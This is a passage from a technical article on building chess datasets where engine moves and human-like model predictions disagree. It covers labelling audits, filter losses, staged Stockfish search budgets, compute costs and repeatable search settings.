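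Labellers auditing the positions should also give their reasons, because they may approve a position for a tactic that doesn't work. In the grandmaster study, Schut and colleagues marked a correct move as wrong if the player's comments showed incorrect reasoning.

Suppose the labellers approve 180 of 200 positions. The estimated precision is 90%, and the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

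With p = 0.9, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the interval is about 85% to 93%. It accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes by the labellers. The grandmasters had two hours for their first 12 to 16 puzzles, or about 8 to 10 minutes each. At that pace, one person would need about 25 to 33 hours to label 200 positions.

The sample should include rejected positions, mixed in so that the labellers can't tell which is which. Otherwise a builder could reach high precision by throwing away most of the useful positions, and nobody would notice. In this invented example, the labellers check 100 positions removed by each filter:

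| Filter | Positions removed | Useful among 100 checked | Estimated useful positions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided games | 150,000 | 1 | 1,500 |
| Draws with many adequate moves | 120,000 | 2 | 2,400 |
| Short forced wins | 80,000 | 6 | 4,800 |
| Near-duplicates | 40,000 | 3 | 1,200 |
| Known endgames | 10,000 | 15 | 1,500 |

The endgame filter has the highest error rate, but the filter for short wins removes the largest number of useful positions. If the final dataset has 100,000 positions and 90% of them are useful, the filters have kept about 89% of the useful ones (90,000 of 101,400). The estimates for individual filters are rough. Finding 6 useful positions in a sample of 100 is consistent with a loss of about 2,200 to 10,000 useful ones, so the builder should check more of the short wins before changing that rule.

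The builder should publish the number of positions that each filter removed. These counts depend on the order of the filters, since a drawn endgame with six pieces may fail two filters but is counted only under the first. Publishing how many positions each filter would remove on its own avoids this dependence. Storing the removed positions with the reason for each removal lets anyone who disagrees with a filter restore them.

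## What it costs to process millions of positions

Nearly all of the pipeline's computation is engine search. With several stages, the total is:

total cost = N × (f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₖcₖ)

Here N is the initial number of positions, cᵢ is the cost per position at stage i, and fᵢ is the share of those N positions that reaches stage i. Every position goes through the first stage, so f₁ is 1.

### A worked budget

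Suppose a builder starts with ten million positions, runs a second search on 500,000 of them, and runs a third on 50,000.

| Search | Positions | Nodes per position | Total nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 1.0 trillion |
| Second | 500,000 | 5 million | 2.5 trillion |
| Third | 50,000 | 40 million | 2.0 trillion |
| All three | | | 5.5 trillion |

Searching all ten million positions at 40 million nodes would take 400 trillion nodes, about 73 times as many.

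The two later searches make up more than 80% of the staged total, so the total depends heavily on how many positions pass the first threshold. If 10% passed instead of 5%, and a tenth of those still went on to the longest search, the total would rise to 10 trillion nodes. Searching the engine's move and the popular human move separately, each with the full node budget, would double the number of nodes in the later searches.

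An extra stage saves computation when c + qC < C, where c is the computation it uses per position, C is the computation the next search uses per position, and q is the share of positions it passes on. The 5-million-node search passes a tenth of its positions to the 40-million-node search, so the average is 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 9 million nodes per position instead of 40 million.

### From nodes to hours and money

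At a million nodes per second per core, the staged search takes about 1,500 core-hours and the full-depth search about 111,000. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260524-1217* (2026) records a test in which a May 2026 development version of Stockfish reached 230.5 million nodes per second on 256 threads, or about 0.9 million per thread. At that speed, the two searches would take roughly 1,700 and 123,000 thread-hours. A machine with 64 such threads would finish the staged search in 27 hours and the full-depth search in 80 days.

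Speed varies a lot between machines and Stockfish versions. In *AMD 9950x with Stockfish*, a 2024 discussion on the computer chess forum TalkChess, one user's six-core processor fell from 13.1 million nodes per second with Stockfish 14.1 to 5.3 million with Stockfish 17. Another user's 16-core processor fell only from 43.4 million to 40.3 million. With version 17, the first machine searched about 0.9 million nodes per second per core and the second about 2.5 million. Dataset builders can measure their own machines with the speedtest command, introduced in Stockfish 17.1.

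The price is the number of core-hours multiplied by the hourly rate. At an assumed 5 US cents per hour for each thread, the staged search would cost about $85 and the full-depth search about $6,200. Comparing real rates requires knowing what each provider counts as a processor. Each virtual processor on Amazon's C8a machines is a whole physical core, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 C8a instances*. On other machines, two threads that share a core may count as two processors, each usually slower than a whole core.

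Node counts don't include the time it takes to send each position to the engine. *Generating Chess Puzzles Fast with Rust and Stockfish* (2022) describes a program that searches Lichess games for blunders. Stockfish took 0.88 seconds to process 576 moves at 10,000 nodes each, and 0.41 seconds at 1,000 nodes each. Cutting the nodes by 90% only halved the time, which implies a fixed overhead of about 0.6 milliseconds per move. This hardly matters for a 100,000-node search, which takes over 100 milliseconds on one thread. But an earlier version of the program resent the engine's settings before every search, which added about 100 milliseconds each time, or about 280 hours over ten million positions.

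### What comparable projects spent

The worked budget is small compared with those of several real projects.

| Project | Positions | Search | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acher and Esnault | 270 million | Depth 20 | About 50 years (estimate) |
| ChessBench | 530 million | 50 ms for each legal move | About 24 years |
| Lichess puzzles | 6.1 million puzzles kept | 40 million nodes per position | Over 100 years |
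| Worked budget | 10 million | 100,000 to 40 million nodes | About 0.2 years |

Acher and Esnault (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*, based their estimate of computing time on about 6 seconds per position on a basic machine. For the analysis itself, they used more than 200 cores of a computing grid for two months. They stored only Stockfish's best line for each position, so you can't tell from their data how much worse a different move would have been.

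*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ChessBench, a dataset for training networks to imitate Stockfish without search. It contains 15.3 billion evaluations, one for each legal move in each position. At 50 milliseconds each, these would take a single worker about 8,850 days, close to the reported 8,864.

A position has about 30 legal moves on average, so ChessBench spends roughly 1.5 seconds on each position. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish the same time for an ordinary search, it reached a rating of 2935 in their tournament, compared with 2711 when it divided the time equally among the moves. Dividing the time equally wastes much of it on bad moves, which is a reason to use separate searches only for the two moves the builder wants to compare.

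Lichess' *New Puzzles are here!* announces a puzzle set made with Stockfish 12 at a limit of 40 million nodes per position. Lichess equates this to more than 80 million nodes from before the engine switched to a neural network evaluation. After allowing for this change, the limit was 16 times that of the previous set. Node counts from different versions therefore don't measure the same amount of work.

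According to Lichess, the positions for the long search came from 600 million games that already had computer analysis. A hundred years of processor time divided by 6.1 million puzzles is almost nine minutes per puzzle, enough for about 13 searches of 40 million nodes at a million nodes per second. Some of these searches would have been on later moves in the solution, and others on positions that never became puzzles.

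### Which test to run first

Tests that need no engine should come first. Acher and Esnault started with 380 million positions and removed 110 million by merging duplicates and skipping known openings. At 6 seconds per position, this saved about 21 years of computation.

The human-like model also takes little compute to run. It evaluates each position once and can process many positions together on a graphics processor (GPU). If a GPU handled 5,000 positions per second (an assumed figure), ten million would take 33 minutes, and predictions at four ratings would take a little over two hours.

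The human-like model can't select disagreement positions by itself, because the test uses the probability it gives the engine's move, and the builder doesn't know that move yet. If the model gives one move 95% and the engine prefers another, the position is one of the strongest disagreements in the collection. The builder can run the model first and store its predictions, but should not discard any positions, even those that look uninteresting because the model is confident, until the engine has chosen a move.

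The stored predictions can then save a lot of engine time. To calculate the move gap, the engine often has to search the popular human move separately. Suppose the engine's choice has a human probability below 5% in 15% of the positions. If only those positions get the extra search, at 100,000 nodes each, it takes 0.15 trillion nodes instead of 1 trillion.

A builder could replace the first engine search with Leela's policy, which also needs just one evaluation per position. In the ChessBench study, Leela's policy solved 88.6% of a set of Lichess puzzles, compared with 99.6% when Leela ran 400 simulations per move. The policy would miss many tactical moves, but it might be good enough to choose which positions in a very large pool to search.

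### Reusing stored evaluations

The public Lichess file of nearly 395 million evaluated positions can replace the first search. For ten million positions, this saves only 1 trillion of the 5.5 trillion nodes. The greater benefit is a much larger starting pool. Searching the whole file at 100,000 nodes per position would take about 12,200 thread-hours, while running the human-like model over it would take about 22 hours on one GPU at the speed assumed above.

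The file is growing quickly. A version Lichess published in January 2025 had 191 million positions and 482 million stored lines, or about 2.5 lines per position. Many positions therefore have evaluations for only one or two first moves. If the popular human move isn't one of those moves, the engine still has to search it.

Uneven search effort can also distort results. The deepest search in the sample entry covered 207 million nodes, five times the Lichess puzzle budget, but other positions may have had only a few seconds of search. People probably let the engine run longest on positions that interested them. If disagreements were more common among deeply searched positions, the cause could be search depth, the users' choice of positions, or both.

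The file lacks some information that the pipeline needs. It doesn't identify the source game, so the builder can't limit the dataset to one position per game, keep games together when splitting the data, or give Maia-3 the move history. It also doesn't record which version of Stockfish produced each evaluation. Because users can analyse any position, some positions may never have occurred in a game.

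ChessBench is more uniform and has a value for every legal move. With a human-like model, a builder could calculate all three measures of disagreement for its 530 million positions without running an engine. But the evaluations are shallow, and every forced mate counts as 100%, so a mate in two gets the same value as a mate in twelve. The positions are also shuffled, and the games come from February 2023, within the period covered by Maia-3's training data. A builder could use ChessBench to find candidates and then search the best of them again with a current engine.

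### What a shallow first search loses

The blunder-finding program mentioned above used two searches like those in the pipeline. A 1,000-node search picked out 86 possible blunders, and a 10,000-node search confirmed 51 of them. The programmer acknowledged that the short search also missed some blunders but did not count them, because a month of Lichess games contained far more than enough.

A short search is adequate for puzzles of that kind because they can use any blunder. It would bias a disagreement dataset, though, because it systematically misses the moves that take longest to find. Some of these moves depend only on long calculation, but others may begin plans whose benefits appear many moves later.

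The builder can estimate how many real disagreements the first search missed by searching a random sample of the rejected positions more deeply. In the worked budget, the first search rejects 9.5 million positions. Suppose the builder samples 19,000 of them and finds 20 real disagreements. Each sampled position represents 500 rejected ones, so the first search missed about 10,000 disagreements, with a 95% interval of roughly 6,000 to 15,000. If the pipeline kept 40,000 real disagreements, it found about 80% of the total. At 5 million nodes per position, checking the sample adds less than 2% to the budget.

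The overall figure can hide a serious loss, as in this invented breakdown:

| Engine's move first appears | Found | Lost | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the first search | 39,000 | 1,000 | 97.5% |
| Only in a longer search | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| All | 40,000 | 10,000 | 80% |

This dataset would give researchers a badly wrong estimate of how often engines and people disagree because of deep ideas. Publishing the breakdown would let them correct the estimate.

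Estimating how many real disagreements the threshold discards requires sampling both the positions that narrowly failed and those that clearly failed. Positions that narrowly failed are more likely to be real disagreements, but the others can contain just as many in total. Suppose 500,000 positions narrowly failed and 1% of them are real disagreements, while the other 9 million clearly failed and only one in 1,800 is real. Each group contains 5,000 lost disagreements, so sampling only the first would underestimate the loss by half.

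### More positions or deeper searches

Billions of positions are available, so a builder with a fixed amount of compute can make up for a weak first search by starting with more positions. The table below compares three first searches, each using 5.5 trillion nodes in total, including later searches. It assumes that 0.5% of the starting positions are real disagreements, that a fifth of these depend on a move that only a longer search finds, and that each position sent on takes another 9 million nodes on average. These assumptions are invented, as are the shares of positions sent on and disagreements found.

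| Nodes in first search | Sent on | Real disagreements found | Positions affordable | Total found | Late-appearing moves among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8% | 60% | 7.4 million | 22,300 | 150 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 80% | 10 million | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| 500,000 | 4% | 90% | 6.4 million | 28,800 | 3,500 |

In this example, the 20,000-node search saves no compute overall because it passes so many false alarms to the later searches. The 100,000-node search finds the most disagreements overall, but the 500,000-node search finds over three times as many late-appearing moves, from fewer starting positions. The best choice depends on whether the builder wants more disagreements or more late-appearing moves.

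The real shares will differ, but a pilot can measure them. The builder could run a long search on each of 20,000 randomly sampled positions and record the engine's move at several smaller node counts along the way. If the 0.5% rate is right, the pilot would contain only about 100 real disagreements, which is enough to rule out a very poor setting but not to distinguish between similar ones.

### Leela and KataGo

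Leela and KataGo run a large network at almost every new node, usually on a GPU, whereas Stockfish's small network runs quickly on ordinary processors. ChessCoach, an open-source chess engine similar to AlphaZero, reached at most about 500,000 nodes per second with eight GPUs or similar chips, in simple positions where it could reuse earlier results. Leela's speed will differ, but the figure gives a rough idea of the scale.

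At that speed, the example budget of 5.5 trillion nodes would take all eight chips 127 days. Leela needs far fewer nodes, though. In the ChessBench study's tournament, it reached a rating of 2858 with 400 simulations, close to Stockfish's 2935 with 1.5 seconds per position. A first search of ten million positions at 400 nodes each would use 4 billion nodes and take a little over two hours on the eight chips. Even if Leela ran at a tenth of that speed, the search would take less than a day.

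A deep check of the final 50,000 positions, at 40 million nodes each, would take 46 days on the eight chips. Searching one million nodes per position would take 28 hours, which is more reasonable for a second check of positions that Stockfish has already checked. Short searches use GPUs most efficiently when the program works on many positions at once, because the network can then evaluate them in large batches.

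In Go, KataGo would normally have to do every search itself, because Go has no equivalent of Stockfish to screen positions first using little compute. The builder may need to start with fewer positions or use KataGo's policy to choose which ones to search.

### Making the searches repeatable

Limiting searches by time makes the results depend on the computer and on whatever else it is running. A faster processor, for example, would search more nodes within ChessBench's 50-millisecond limit. Limiting searches by number of nodes avoids this. Depth is less useful as a limit because it doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of work. In the Lichess sample entry, a search to depth 31 that returned three lines used 162 million nodes, while one to depth 34 that returned two lines used 93 million.

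A search on several threads can give different results even with the same settings, because the threads share their findings and the timing varies slightly. In *Reminder*, a 2025 TalkChess discussion, a user ran Stockfish 17.1 repeatedly on one position with two threads, restarting the engine each time. The first dozen solving times ranged from 3.46 to 12.77, presumably in seconds. Processing millions of positions doesn't require multi-threaded searches, because the builder can keep every core busy by running many single-threaded copies of the engine. Stockfish 18 made this more efficient by letting the copies share one set of network weights in memory.

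The hash table, where the engine stores results for reuse, also affects the search. In the blunder-finding experiment, the 10,000-node search found 41 blunders when it ran on every move. With a filter in front of it, the search confirmed 51, then 45 after the programmer increased the hash size, although adding a filter should never increase the count. The program used ten threads and apparently kept stored results from one position to the next, and either could explain the differences. Fixing the hash size and clearing the table before each position removes the second cause.

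A builder also shouldn't change engine versions partway through a dataset. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, has a new main network and drops the smaller second network of earlier versions. Its developers report a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18, so the same node limit will often give different evaluations. To confirm that a copy of the engine behaves as intended, the builder can run its built-in benchmark, which counts the nodes in a fixed set of searches. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) lists the correct count for the release as 2,497,913.

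Version 19 also stops immediately if it receives an invalid position. This keeps bad data out of the results, but one faulty entry could end a run of millions of positions. The builder should check them beforehand and save the results in small batches.

Along with each evaluation, the dataset should record:

- the engine version and network file
- the node limit and the number of nodes actually searched
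- the number of threads, the hash size and whether the builder cleared the hash
- the number of lines requested and any restriction on the first move
- whether the engine could use tablebases
- the version of the human-like model and its rating settings

These records take up little space compared with the games. *Aix*, a blog post about a tool for searching the Lichess database, gives the size of the games as over 2 terabytes compressed and over 15 uncompressed. Acher and Esnault's engine logs took up about 1.5 terabytes for 270 million positions, or less than 6 kilobytes each. At that rate, complete logs for ten million positions would take up about 56 gigabytes, which is small enough that a builder can easily keep the logs for rejected positions too.
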